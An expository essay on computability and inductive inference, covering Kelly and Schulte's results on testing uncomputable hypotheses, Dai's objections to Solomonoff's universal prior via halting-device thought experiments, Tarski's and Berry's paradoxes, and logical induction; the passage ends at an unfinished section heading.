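The box with two lamps gives less information than the display and is harder to test. Running the programs will eventually expose any wrong red lamp, but never a wrong green one.

The person can still refute the whole hypothesis in the limit. She runs all the programs on her list side by side and answers "false" by default. She tracks how far down the list she can go before reaching a green-lamp program that hasn't stopped yet. Whenever she gets further than before, she answers "true" once. If a red-lamp program ever stops, she answers "false" from then on.

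If the box is right, every green-lamp program eventually stops, so she keeps moving down the list forever and answers "true" infinitely often. If a green lamp is wrong, she never gets past that program, and her answers settle on "false". They also settle on "false" if a red lamp is wrong. This is a weak kind of success, because she may answer "false" most of the time even if the box is right.

Kelly and Schulte proved that no program can verify this hypothesis, even in the limit. To do so, a program would have to answer "true" every time from some point on, say after the thousandth lamp, if the lamps matched the hypothesis's predictions. It would also have to answer something else infinitely often on any other infinite sequence of lamps.

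We could then use this program to solve the halting problem. We list all possible records of lamps, two of length one, four of length two and so on. We cross out a record, along with all its continuations, if the program gives any answer except "true" after the thousandth lamp. The correct record always survives. Suppose that, at every length, some surviving record had the 50th lamp wrong. Each record can be extended by one lamp in only two ways, so König's lemma would give an infinite sequence with that wrong lamp whose opening records all survived. The program's answers would settle on "true" for that false sequence, which contradicts our assumption. So beyond some length, all surviving records have the same 50th lamp, and it is the correct one. The same method works for every other lamp. We don't need to know that the program settles after a thousand lamps, since some version of the procedure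 contains the right number.

A correct box and a correct display are equally hard to predict, because anyone with the display could work out which lamp should light, and anyone with the box could run each green-lamp program until it stopped and record the step. But the person cannot test the box by turning its lamps into halting times, because if a green lamp were wrong, she would wait forever for that program to stop.

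### Finitely many or infinitely many readings

The argument about crossing out records isn't specific to the halting problem. Kelly and Schulte apply it to any hypothesis that fixes every observation, provided the instrument has only finitely many possible readings. If a program can refute such a hypothesis with certainty, or even verify it in the limit, then a program can also derive all its predictions. The view that testing requires deriving predictions is therefore correct in this setting.

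The argument fails for the display because the display can show any whole number. Suppose a program has run for a million steps without stopping. We can cross out the records in which the display gives it a halting time from 1 to a million, but infinitely many larger numbers remain, as well as 0. If the program never stops, we eventually cross out each positive number, but we never reach a point where only 0 is left.

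The way the display shows its numbers therefore matters. Suppose it prints them one digit at a time, with a mark at the end of each number. Each observation is now one of finitely many symbols, so by Kelly and Schulte's result no program can refute with certainty the hypothesis that every number ends and is correct. The display might print digits forever for a program that never stops, and at each stage the person would see the beginning of a huge number that could still turn out to be correct. She can use her original test only if she assumes that every number ends.

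Even with two lamps, testing a hypothesis can be easier than deriving its predictions if it leaves some observations open. "Every red lamp is right" can be refuted with certainty. It predicts a green lamp for each program that stops and makes no prediction for the others. A program can list these predictions by running all the programs, but it cannot always tell when the hypothesis makes no prediction.

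When an observation has infinitely many possible readings, a program may even be able to decide a hypothesis with certainty without being able to derive its predictions. Kelly and Schulte give an example in which the first observation is the number of a program, and a later observation, at a position fixed by the first, is another number. The hypothesis is that this second number is either 0 or a number of steps within which the program stops. A tester who sees the second number can decide whether the hypothesis is true by running the program for that many steps. But before she sees it, the hypothesis predicts a 0 exactly when the program never stops, and no program can determine this in every case.

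### Predictions beyond the arithmetical hierarchy

The display's correct answers are limit-computable, since the person can say 0 until a program stops and then give the step at which it stopped. Kelly and Schulte found that a hypothesis can be refutable with certainty even when its predictions are far more complex than this. The hypothesis in their example fixes every observation, yet its predictions lie beyond every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. The example builds on a result of David Hilbert and Paul Bernays about defining arithmetical truth.

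In a slightly simplified version, a third device answers questions at every level of the hierarchy. At level one, the question is whether a given program stops on a given input x. At level two, it is whether there is a number k such that the program never stops when given both x and k. At each higher level, it is whether there is a number k for which the answer to the corresponding question one level down is "no". Each level contains questions that cannot be stated at any lower level, so no single level covers all the device's answers.

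If the device only answered "yes" or "no", no program could refute with certainty the hypothesis that it is always right. So, like the display, it adds a number to each "yes". At level one, the number is the step at which the program stops. At higher levels, it is the smallest k that works. The person can test each kind of answer as follows:

| Answer | Test |
|---|---|
| "Yes, at step t" (level one) | Run the program for t steps and check that it stops then |
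| "No" (level one) | Keep running the program and reject the hypothesis if it stops |
| "Yes, k" (higher levels) | Check that the answer one level down is "no" for k and "yes" for all smaller numbers |
| "No" (higher levels) | Check that the answer one level down is "yes" for every number, as those answers arrive |

These tests will expose any wrong answer. Suppose the device answers "no" to a level-two question, but the program never stops when given x and 7. The person will eventually see the device's level-one answer for x and 7. If that answer is "no", it contradicts the level-two answer. If it is "yes, at step 4,000", she can run the program and see that it doesn't stop at that step. Similarly, a wrong answer at any higher level leads to either a contradiction or another wrong answer one level down. If no contradiction appears, the wrong answers continue down to level one, where running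 the program reveals the mistake.

The person may have to wait for more observations to detect a mistake, whereas with the display she needs only more computing time. The hypothesis is already false when the wrong level-two answer arrives, but no general procedure could establish this from the record so far. She needs the answer for x and 7, which may come much later. Kelly and Schulte suggest that this makes the distinction between formal and empirical inquiry less clear, because the tester uses future data to find out whether a hypothesis is logically consistent with past data.

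### Why a computable conditionalizer fails

A conditionalizer, who updates a fixed prior by Bayes' rule, cannot wait in this way. A hypothesis that is inconsistent with the data has probability zero given the data, so a conditionalizer must give it up as soon as it becomes inconsistent, even if the inconsistency is very hard to discover.

For example, suppose the display shows 0 for a program that stops after 10^17 steps, the running time in one of Geroch and Hartle's examples. The hypothesis that the display is always right is now false, so a conditionalizer must immediately give it probability zero. The person tests the display by running the program at a billion steps per second, and will find the mistake after about three years.

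Kelly and Schulte prove a general result about this that also applies to the display. Suppose a program could calculate a conditionalizer's probability that the display is always right, given any record, and that this probability approached 1 if the display was always right. The program could then find the correct answer for, for example, the 50th program on the list. It would search possible records of at least 50 answers until it found one that gave the hypothesis a positive probability. Such a record exists because the probability approaches 1 as the correct record grows. Any mistake in the record would have reduced the probability to zero, so its 50th entry must be correct. The same search would solve the halting problem for every program on the list.

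A computable reasoner can therefore become confident that the display is right, when it is, only if she doesn't follow Bayes' rule. For instance, after n answers she could report a confidence of 1 − 1/(n + 1) that the display is always right, and drop to zero when she finds a mistake. Her confidence approaches 1 if the display is always right and eventually falls to zero if it isn't. She violates Bayes' rule only some of the time, including between a mistake and its discovery.

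A conditionalizer without computational limits could avoid this problem by giving half her prior probability to the hypothesis that the display is always right. She would spread the other half so that every finite record gets some probability but no individual infinite sequence gets any. If the display is always right, her probability for the hypothesis approaches 1. Otherwise, it falls to zero at the first mistake. A conditionalizer with a halting device could do the same, because she could use the device to check immediately whether a program that got a 0 ever stops.

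Kelly and Schulte prove that no conditionalizer whose probabilities are definable in arithmetic can succeed with the hypothesis about the device that answers questions at every level of the hierarchy. This rules out conditionalizers with access to a halting device or to the answers at any other fixed level. An ordinary program can nevertheless refute the hypothesis with certainty.

They also give a stronger example, which we can describe as a maze. The first observation is a number that encodes the maze, which may have infinitely many passages leading from each junction. Each later observation gives a route into the maze. The hypothesis is that every route extends the previous one by one more junction, forever. A program can check each step, so if the hypothesis is false, it can refute it with certainty by waiting for a route that doesn't extend the previous one in this way. If the maze contains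 no endless route, the hypothesis is already false after the first observation. A conditionalizer would need to recognise this from the number alone, which is harder than any question in the arithmetical hierarchy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Bayesian updating does not allow waiting for more evidence as a scientific strategy. It also reports the philosopher John Earman's conjecture that if a problem has a reliable method, it has one that uses Bayesian updating. Cory Juhl proved this for problems with only two possible observations, but the general case is still open. The display shows that the conjecture fails if both methods have to be computable.

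### Success with probability 1

Bayesians can reply that a conditionalizer's own prior gives probability 1 to her success. Kelly and Schulte acknowledge that, for every conditionalizer and every hypothesis definable in arithmetic, this prior gives probability 1 to the set of sequences on which her probability for the hypothesis approaches 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

This is not very reassuring in the case of the display. Only one infinite sequence of answers is entirely correct, and it is uncomputable, so a computable prior gives it probability zero. A computable conditionalizer is therefore certain from the start that the display will make a mistake. If the display is in fact a halting-time device, she is wrong, and it doesn't help her that her prior gave this possibility probability zero.

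On the other hand, it would be too strict to always demand success on every possible sequence. The person's estimate of a coin's bias converges to the true value only with probability 1. A fair coin could land heads forever, and then no method could learn from the tosses that it was fair. Kelly and Schulte leave it to the reader to choose the appropriate standard, but they point out that a computable method meets the stricter one for their hypothesis. There is then less reason to settle for success with probability 1.

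Others would keep probability at the centre of scientific method. Suppes (1998), in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, described the book's thesis that computability should replace probability in this role as extravagant. In a related dispute, Belot has argued that Bayesians are too confident that they will converge to the truth. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Jessi Cisewski and colleagues (2018) replied in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that the conditions behind his criticism are self-defeating and require extreme prior opinions, for example about how observed frequencies behave in the long run. This reply doesn't address the objection in the display, that a simple program succeeds on every sequence and a computable conditionalizer doesn't.

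### How contrived the examples are

Kelly and Schulte admit that they tailored their main hypothesis to prove the theorem. They ask whether it is an isolated curiosity and whether any hypothesis of scientific interest has the same properties. Later work in computability theory has found other examples. *A $\Pi^0_2$ Singleton of Minimal Arithmetic Degree* (2023) constructs a tree that a program can explore and that has exactly one infinite path. This path lies outside the arithmetical hierarchy. The hypothesis that the observations follow this path determines every observation, and a program can refute it by checking whether each new observation stays in the tree. But this example doesn't come from a scientific theory either.

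Kelly and Schulte hoped that research on computability in physics, such as Pour-El and Richards's, would provide more natural examples, but it had not yet produced predictions this complex. The wave with amplitude K at its centre encodes only the answers to the halting problem, so it is about as complex as the halting-time display and far less complex than the device that answers questions at every level.

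## Whether a prior can allow for every uncomputable world

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The universal mixture gives probability zero to every uncomputable sequence, including the sequence of lamps that a halting device would show. Dai argued that a good prior should not rule out such a device in advance, and that every prior we could define has a blind spot of the same kind.

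### The aliens' offer

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined aliens telling Earth that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They offer to sell halting devices that answer one question an hour, and give away one sample, which nobody may open. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. Many people want to buy a device, but an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud blocks the sales. The AI's prior is a form of the universal mixture, which gives halting devices probability zero, so the AI concludes that the sample has been right by chance.

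The objection has four premises:

1. A good prior gives some positive probability to every hypothesis that has a finite description.
2. "This box is right about every program" has a finite description.
3. The universal mixture gives this hypothesis probability zero.
4. A sensible person would give it a small positive probability, and might come to believe it after enough successful tests.

The first three premises imply that the universal mixture is not a good prior. The fourth is the main reason to accept the first.

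A prior can give positive probability to only countably many sequences, since at most ten can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can each have 1/100 or more, and so on. There are also only countably many finite descriptions, so counting alone does not make the first premise impossible to satisfy. A prior could give the first description a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on.

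The third premise holds if the person types in every program on her list in order, because every lamp is then right only if the lamps follow the halting sequence. The mixture does give positive probability to part of the hypothesis, namely that every *red* lamp is right. For example, a computable box could light the red lamp only for programs it recognises as simple endless loops, and the green lamp for all others. Its red lamps would all be right, even though many of its green ones would be wrong.

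Dai restated the objection in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012). One reader replied that the mixture assigns probabilities to observations, not to what a device really is, and that every finite record has a positive probability. Both points are correct, but they don't answer the objection. A halting device would produce one particular infinite sequence of observations, and the mixture assigns that sequence probability zero.

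### Tarski's theorem and boxes that decide truth

Basing the prior on more powerful machines still leaves out some uncomputable worlds. If the prior is based on programs that can use a halting device, for example, the halting sequence gets positive probability. But these programs have their own halting problem, and the new prior gives probability zero to a box that solves it. Another reader of the 2012 post suggested redefining "computable" to include whatever the aliens' box can do, which leads to the same difficulty with a more powerful box.

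Dai had earlier proposed basing the prior directly on set theory, a language that can express almost all of mathematics. In an alphabet of n symbols, each description of length l would add 1/n^l to the probability of the object it describes. (The descriptions need a format in which none is the beginning of another, because otherwise the total would be infinite.) This prior gives positive probability to a halting device and to many more powerful boxes. However, Dai realised that it gives probability zero to a box that decides whether any given statement of set theory is true.

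The reason is a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski. For arithmetic, the theorem is that if each sentence is given its own code number, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the code numbers of the true sentences.

The proof is another diagonal argument. We list all the formulas that have one blank for a number, such as "__ is even". Suppose that arithmetic could define truth. We could then write this formula:

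"Filling the blank in formula number __ with that formula's own number does not give a true sentence."

A program can do the filling in, and arithmetic can describe anything a program does, so this is a formula of arithmetic. It has one blank, so it is on the list, say at number k. Filling its blank with k gives a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true. This is a contradiction, so arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The same proof works for set theory and any other language that can express arithmetic and "not".

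A reader of the 2012 post suspected that a truth-deciding box is impossible. If the box answers questions about the whole universe, someone could ask it whether it will answer "no" to this very question. Dai replied that his box decides only the sentences of one language, which cannot describe the box. A richer language can describe the box without contradiction.

Dai wanted either a method of induction that gives positive probability, for any formal language, to a device that decides truth in that language, or a principled reason for giving such devices probability zero. A participant answered that the problem is the phrase "any formal language", because given any set of languages, no language in the set can define truth for all of them together. Dai agreed that Tarski's theorem causes trouble well beyond attempts to improve on Solomonoff induction.

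### Berry's paradox and dominance

Dai's second argument adapts Berry's paradox and does not need a box. The paradox comes from phrases such as "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words". This phrase seems to define that number in only thirteen words.

In the 2009 discussion, Dai considered any prior P over the whole numbers and a number T, a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) made of more than seven trillion 3s. Let x be the smallest number for which P(x) is less than 1/T, which exists because the probabilities add up to at most 1. "The smallest number that P gives a probability below 1/T" is a short description of x, so a prior that favours short descriptions should not make x so improbable. P does, by the definition of x, so P is not such a prior.

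The prior probability of x can be far more than 1/T even if P, whose description is part of the description of x, takes many digits to describe. If describing P takes a million binary digits, describing x takes only slightly more. A prior that halves the probability for each extra digit would then give x a probability of roughly 1/2^1,000,000, which is still far more than 1/T.

Another reader pointed out that Solomonoff's approach counts only descriptions from which a program can produce the object. No short program prints x if P is the universal mixture. Dai accepted this, but asked how anyone could rule out an uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us. The Berry argument therefore relies on the same intuition as the story about the aliens.

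Abram Demski questioned whether a description's length alone should determine its probability. He asked if Dai could derive the paradox just from the requirement that a universal prior dominate all others, and Dai did so. The following version uses simpler numbers than Dai's. For each n, let xₙ be the smallest number with P(xₙ) below 1/10ⁿ. A new prior P′ assigns xₙ the probability 1/3ⁿ, using the smallest n if several give the same number. All other numbers keep their probabilities from P, scaled so that the total is 1.

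If P gives each number k a probability of 1/2^k, the results include these:

| n | xₙ | P(xₙ) | P′(xₙ) | P′(xₙ) divided by P(xₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/3 | about 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/9 | about 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/27 | about 38 |
| 10 | 34 | about 1/17 billion | 1/59,049 | about 291,000 |

The ratio in the last column grows without limit, so P does not dominate P′. The definition of P′ uses only P and arithmetic, so any language that can express arithmetic and define P can also define P′. Therefore, no prior definable in such a language dominates every other prior definable in it.

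Demski thought that the Berry number might not be well defined. Tarski avoided paradox by arranging languages in a hierarchy where each can define truth only for those below it. Demski argued that the Berry number doesn't fit in this hierarchy because it refers to all the levels at once. Dai answered that for any particular P, the number belongs at most one level above P, and that Demski's problem arises only when someone talks about all well-defined priors together. Demski agreed that this still leaves an easy way to defeat any particular candidate for a universal prior.

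### What each larger prior leaves out

In 1982 the logicians Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir studied priors over languages that contain arithmetic and can also describe observations, such as "the nth lamp is green". They proved that if the observations eventually settle every question the language can express, then a Bayesian's probability for each sentence converges to 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. But this convergence is guaranteed only with probability 1 according to her own prior, so it may fail if that prior gave the true hypothesis probability zero.

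If arithmetic can define a prior, it can also define a sequence to which that prior gives probability zero. Putnam's construction produces such a sequence from the prior, so a definition of the prior in arithmetic yields a definition of the sequence.

We could instead take a weighted average over every sequence that arithmetic can define. This is a valid prior, but arithmetic cannot define it. To define it, we would need a language that can define arithmetical truth, and that language can also define sequences that the prior excludes.

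The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a less drastic extension of Solomonoff's prior, based on machines that may revise their output as long as each digit eventually settles. These machines can produce any limit-computable sequence, including the halting sequence, which needs only a short program. The person's box therefore gets a reasonable prior probability. A box that shows whether a program stops on *every* input gets a prior probability of zero, because that question is not limit-computable.

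| What the prior is based on | A box with positive probability | A box with probability zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | One that runs each program for a million steps | A halting device |
| Programs that may revise their output | A halting device | One that says whether a program stops on every input |
| Formulas of arithmetic | One that says whether a program stops on every input | One that decides every sentence of arithmetic |
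| Formulas of set theory | One that decides every sentence of arithmetic | One that decides every sentence of set theory |

Each step down the table also makes the prior harder to use. A program can approach the universal mixture's forecasts by trial and error, but Demski pointed out that Schmidhuber's prior is not even limit-computable. He thought someone might defend Solomonoff's prior on these grounds as the best we can do. He also suggested approximating part of Schmidhuber's prior by using a theorem prover to find descriptions whose output provably settles.

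Even the meaning of the prior becomes uncertain when it includes descriptions written in set theory. A reader of the 2012 post asked about the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. Dai answered that the description should add to the probability of 0 if the hypothesis is true and to the probability of 1 if it is false, even though nobody knows whether it is true. He hoped that a general theory of mathematical uncertainty would explain how to reason with such a prior.

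Schmidhuber held that a prior should at least be limit-computable, since otherwise we could not formally specify our universe. But we can specify in one sentence a box that shows whether any given program stops on every input, even though no program converges to the box's answers. Schmidhuber's condition restricts priors to those a computer can approach, and we would need a separate argument that it also limits what might be true.

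Many Bayesians never expected to find a universal prior. Sterkenburg describes an established view that a prior expresses a person's assumptions about the world, which nobody can justify absolutely. Any useful prior therefore works well in some circumstances and badly in others. On this view, Dai's arguments show that even someone willing to consider anything she can describe must make such assumptions. They do not show that she should replace the universal mixture, because any other prior would also exclude something.

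### What the excluded hypothesis would add

In 2012 Dai asked whether an AI that approximates Solomonoff's method might be good enough in practice, "even though it wouldn't have what we'd consider correct beliefs". The log-loss bound that Yudkowsky cites is a reason to think so, because it also covers computable reasoners who believe in halting devices.

A reader of the 2012 post described how this would work with the aliens' box. Suppose we ask the box about several programs, then run them and try to forecast the step at which each will stop. A good strategy is to give a program no chance of stopping if the box answered "never stops", and otherwise a small chance of stopping at each step. We combine these forecasts with those of a more cautious method in case the box is wrong. A program can do all of this, so the strategy is on the mixture's list. If the box keeps being right, the mixture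 will come to rely on its answers.

The mixture would even forecast the lamps themselves well. Given how many of the first million or so programs stop, a program can work out which ones do, just as the number 617 was enough for the first thousand. This number takes only about 20 binary digits to write, and about ten more specify the length of the list. So the mixture's total log loss on the first million lamps is at most about 30 bits plus the length of a fixed piece of program text. The mixture loses at least one bit whenever it gives the correct outcome a probability of 1/2 or less, so the same bound applies to its number of wrong guesses.

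The AI in Dai's story would therefore conclude that some computable process, rather than chance, was producing the sample's correct answers, and would expect the next answers to be right as well. At one question an hour, a million answers would take more than a century. If the AI judged the sale by what buyers were likely to experience, it would have little reason to block the sale.

A forecaster with unlimited computing power who gave the box a prior probability of 1/1,000 would still do better than the mixture. She could work out the right lamp every time, so she would never lose more than about ten bits in total. The mixture's losses grow without limit because it gives the halting sequence probability zero, but they grow slowly, by about ten bits for each thousandfold increase in the number of lamps. A computable person can't match this forecaster, because she can't work out the right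 lamp every time.

Ben Goertzel, in *RE: is induction unformalizable?* (2005), went further and argued that these paradoxes never arise in the experience of any finite system. He preferred theories in which statements get their meaning from a reasoner's experience. If he is right, a prior that covers every possible finite experience leaves nothing out. But the person can understand the difference between "right about every program" and "right about every program that anyone will ever test", even though nothing she experiences will show her which is true.

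### A computable impostor

Suppose the aliens are frauds, and their box very quickly runs each program for up to 10^100 steps. It lights the green lamp if the program has stopped by then and the red lamp otherwise. This fake box is computable, and its answers differ from a real halting device's only for programs that stop after more than 10^100 steps.

Suppose the person's prior probability is 1/1,000 for a halting device and 1/100 for this impostor. Both hypotheses give probability 1 to each lamp that she sees, as long as her programs are all ones on which they agree. However many programs she tests, Bayes' rule gives

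P(halting device | record) / P(impostor | record) = (1/1,000 × 1) / (1/100 × 1) = 1/10.

Even if the tests refute every other hypothesis, the impostor will remain ten times as probable as the halting device, so her probability for the halting device can rise to at most 1/11.

She can break this deadlock by testing the device on a program that counts to 10^100 + 1 and then stops. She knows without running it that it stops. A halting device would light the green lamp and the impostor would light the red one, so a single answer refutes one of the two hypotheses.

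A more sophisticated impostor might instead search for proofs, lighting the green lamp only if a particular formal system contains a proof, at most 10^100 symbols long, that the program stops. The person can write a program that searches these proofs for one showing that the program itself stops, then loops forever if it finds one and stops otherwise. If the formal system proves only true statements, there is no such proof, so the program stops and the impostor wrongly lights the red lamp. To use this test, the person has to know or guess the formal system.

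No finite record rules out every impostor, because there is always another with a higher limit, but a record can leave only improbable ones. Suppose the person lists impostors with increasing limits and gives the first a prior probability of 1/4, the second 1/8, and so on. She again gives the halting device 1/1,000. Once she has ruled out the first 20 impostors, the rest have a combined prior probability of about one in two million, so the halting device is about 2,000 times as probable as all of them together. She has learned nothing about the 21st impostor, which is improbable because her prior already made it about 4,000 times less probable than the halting device.

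Whether the prior probability is zero therefore matters more than how large it is. Someone who gives the halting device a prior probability of zero, as the mixture does, will move on to the next impostor each time she rules one out. But no program can carry out the updating that favours the halting device in every case, because every computable prior gives the halting sequence probability zero.

### Believing in the box with a computable brain

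Suppose the person's brain is computable and she says she is 90% confident that the box is a halting device. No computable prior over sequences of lamps can assign that 90% probability.

Her probabilities may be inconsistent. Suppose the 50th program on her list stops, but only after a very long time. If the box is right about every program, the 50th lamp will be green. Someone who is 90% confident that it is, and who knows every mathematical fact, must give the green lamp at least 90%. She has the same confidence in the box but doesn't know that the program stops, so she may give the green lamp 50%. That forecast is sensible given what she knows, but it conflicts with her belief about the box because the program stops.

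Her belief can still guide what she does. When a red lamp lights, she stops waiting for the program to finish. To find out whether a conjecture about whole numbers has a counterexample, she types in a program that searches for one and trusts the lamp. A program can follow these rules, so her behaviour is no evidence that her brain is uncomputable.

Because her way of forecasting is on the mixture's list, the mixture's forecasts will come to resemble hers if she forecasts well, but this does not make it believe in the box. It might even forecast that she will say "this is a halting device" without believing the statement, and it remains certain that the lamps will not all be right. Demski saw his own search for a better prior in a similar way. He did not expect the new prior to forecast much better than Solomonoff's, but he hoped that it would explicitly recognise a halting device when the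 evidence was good enough.

One way to measure a belief like hers is by the bets she would accept. An ordinary bet that the box is always right doesn't work well, because she could lose it but never collect. The essay *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), which links to Dai's 2012 post, considers bets with a different kind of prize, such as the creation of a happy planet far away, which she might care about even if she never hears of it. Suppose she would rather have the planet created if the box is a halting device than if it is an impostor. That preference expresses a belief that goes beyond her forecasts. The essay warns that even this way of defining probabilities fails for sufficiently abstract questions, and recommends asking which action is better instead.

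Dai seems to regard the problem as unsolved. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), his list of problems he has tried to make clearer to others, links to the 2012 post.

In the 2009 discussion, Dai also considered what would happen if a person made uncomputable physics part of her own thinking. A Bayesian is not supposed to change her prior, but Dai suggested that we might treat the person and her box as one extended reasoner with an uncomputable prior. This reasoner could give the halting sequence positive probability and calculate the consequences, because the box would supply the answers. If the box is really just a computer, though, the extended reasoner is still an ordinary program and will be wrong about some programs that stop.

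## Probabilities for statements that no program can decide

Solomonoff's prior and its extensions divide probability among programs or sequences of observations. Another approach assigns probabilities directly to sentences, such as "this program never stops" or "the lamps are right about every program".

### Coherent probabilities on sentences

Gaifman set out the basic rules in 1964. Suppose a person accepts Peano arithmetic, a standard list of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. Her probabilities are coherent if they meet two conditions:

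1. Every sentence that the axioms prove has probability 1.
2. If the axioms prove that two sentences are not both true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities.

The probabilities of a sentence and its negation therefore add up to 1, and a sentence is at least as probable as anything that provably implies it. We can also think of her as dividing her probability among worlds, each of which makes every sentence true or false without contradicting the axioms.

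Gaifman proposed a further condition for sentences that begin with "there exists". The probability that some number has a property must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that in arithmetic this condition leaves only one possible assignment, which gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0.

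For example, if a program never stops, then for each number k the axioms prove that it is still running after k steps, because the proof can go through those steps. "It stops within k steps" therefore has probability zero for every k, and by Gaifman's condition "it stops" has probability zero too. The same reasoning extends to each higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines such probabilities, so no program can compute them.

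### Why exact coherence is uncomputable

Without Gaifman's condition, a person can reach coherent probabilities by trial and error. Mercier and colleagues use a standard construction in which the person goes through all sentences in order. She accepts each sentence unless the axioms and the sentences she has already accepted refute it, in which case she accepts its negation. She can't always tell whether a refutation exists, so she assumes there is none until she finds one, and then revises her choices. The sentences she accepts in the end get probability 1 and the others get 0. A weighted average of several such assignments can give probabilities between 0 and 1.

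Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can compute coherent probabilities. If one could, a second program could go through the sentences and, for each one, accept either it or its negation, choosing one that has positive probability together with everything accepted so far. This program would answer every question of arithmetic without contradicting the axioms. We could then write a program q that looks up the answer to "does q print 0?" and prints 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The axioms prove which number q prints, and this contradicts the answer q looked up.

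Coherence is also too strict a requirement for anyone who hasn't yet worked out all the consequences of her axioms. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, the axioms prove it, so a coherent person must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

### Random theories and selected proofs

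*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) proposed a prior based on drawing sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely, and keeping each one unless it contradicts those already kept. A sentence's prior probability is its chance of ending up true if this process continues forever. Any sentence that is consistent with the axioms has a positive probability, because it might come up first. A program can approximate the prior by trial and error.

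*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, studies priors that meet Gaifman's condition and give positive probability to a wide range of consistent sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the prior Hutter's group defined quite desirable, but note that Will Sawin and Demski proved that no program can approximate it.

A person also needs probabilities while she is still discovering proofs. She might start with computable probabilities that obey only the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and update them by Bayes' rule whenever she learns a theorem. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* argues that someone who chooses which theorems to show her could push her probabilities up or down at will.

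Suppose a reasoner assigns probability 1/2 to a sentence A and to each of ten other sentences, and treats all eleven as independent. She then learns that A implies the first of the ten. This rules out one of the four equally likely combinations of truth values for the two sentences, so the probability of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Once she learns that A implies all ten, the probability falls to 1/(1 + 2^10), or about 0.1%. But if the ten sentences are theorems, they follow from anything, so she has learned nothing relevant to A.

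*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, based on random draws of sentences, that avoids this problem. Until a proof settles a sentence, the sentence and its negation each have a probability at least as high as their chance of being drawn next, so no selection of proofs can push either probability arbitrarily close to zero.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* changes Demski's prior by randomly drawing programs that print sentences. This brings the prior closer to Solomonoff's, but *A problem with the modified Demski prior* gives an argument, with an acknowledged gap, that the modified prior still lacks the good properties of Solomonoff's method for predicting observations.

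### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a method that requires exact coherence only in the limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, calls it a partial solution. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents it as one way to assign something like probabilities to unproved statements.

The method treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Each day the reasoner publishes new prices and learns new theorems. For example, on day n she might learn every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols.

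A trader is a strategy that determines how many shares to buy or sell based on all the prices so far. Its orders must change continuously with the prices. A trader is efficient if a program can write out its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

We value a trader's shares in every plausible world. A plausible world is an assignment of true or false to each sentence that is consistent with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems learned so far true. A trader exploits the prices if its possible gains in plausible worlds grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed a fixed amount. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

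This definition also constrains the prices of sentences that the axioms never settle. Suppose a share in "this program stops" costs 20 cents and one in "this program never stops" costs 30 cents, so a trader can buy both for 50 cents. Exactly one is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth a dollar even if nobody ever proves either sentence. If such prices kept coming up, the trader could exploit them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only when someone found a proof would only predict which sentences have proofs.

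### How the algorithm finds prices

The prices must prevent the traders from making unlimited profits, but the traders' orders depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues first solve this problem for a single trader. Their rule raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy and lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping the price between zero and one dollar. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit.

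A program can search through fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the trader can make at most 1/2^n dollars on day n. The trader's total profit therefore never reaches one dollar.

To handle all efficient traders at once, the algorithm lists them, limits how much each one can lose, and combines their orders into those of a single large trader. Traders later in the list get smaller weights. For example, suppose that at price p a trader with weight 1/2 orders 0.7 − p shares of some sentence and a trader with weight 1/4 orders 0.4 − p, where a negative order is a sale. Their combined order is

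(1/2)(0.7 − p) + (1/4)(0.4 − p) = 0.45 − 0.75p,

which is zero when p = 0.6. The price is a weighted average of the two traders' opinions, and a trader who keeps losing eventually runs out of money to influence it.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) calls this reasoning inductive because it relies on methods that have done well so far. The paper instead looks for a deductive way to estimate a quantity, using arguments about the quantity itself.

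The prices might not exist if traders could change their orders abruptly as the price changes. Consider the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so no price would prevent the trader from profiting. A trader whose orders change continuously with the price must stop trading at some price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the daily prices of such sentences approach 50 cents.

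### One sentence about a program that never stops

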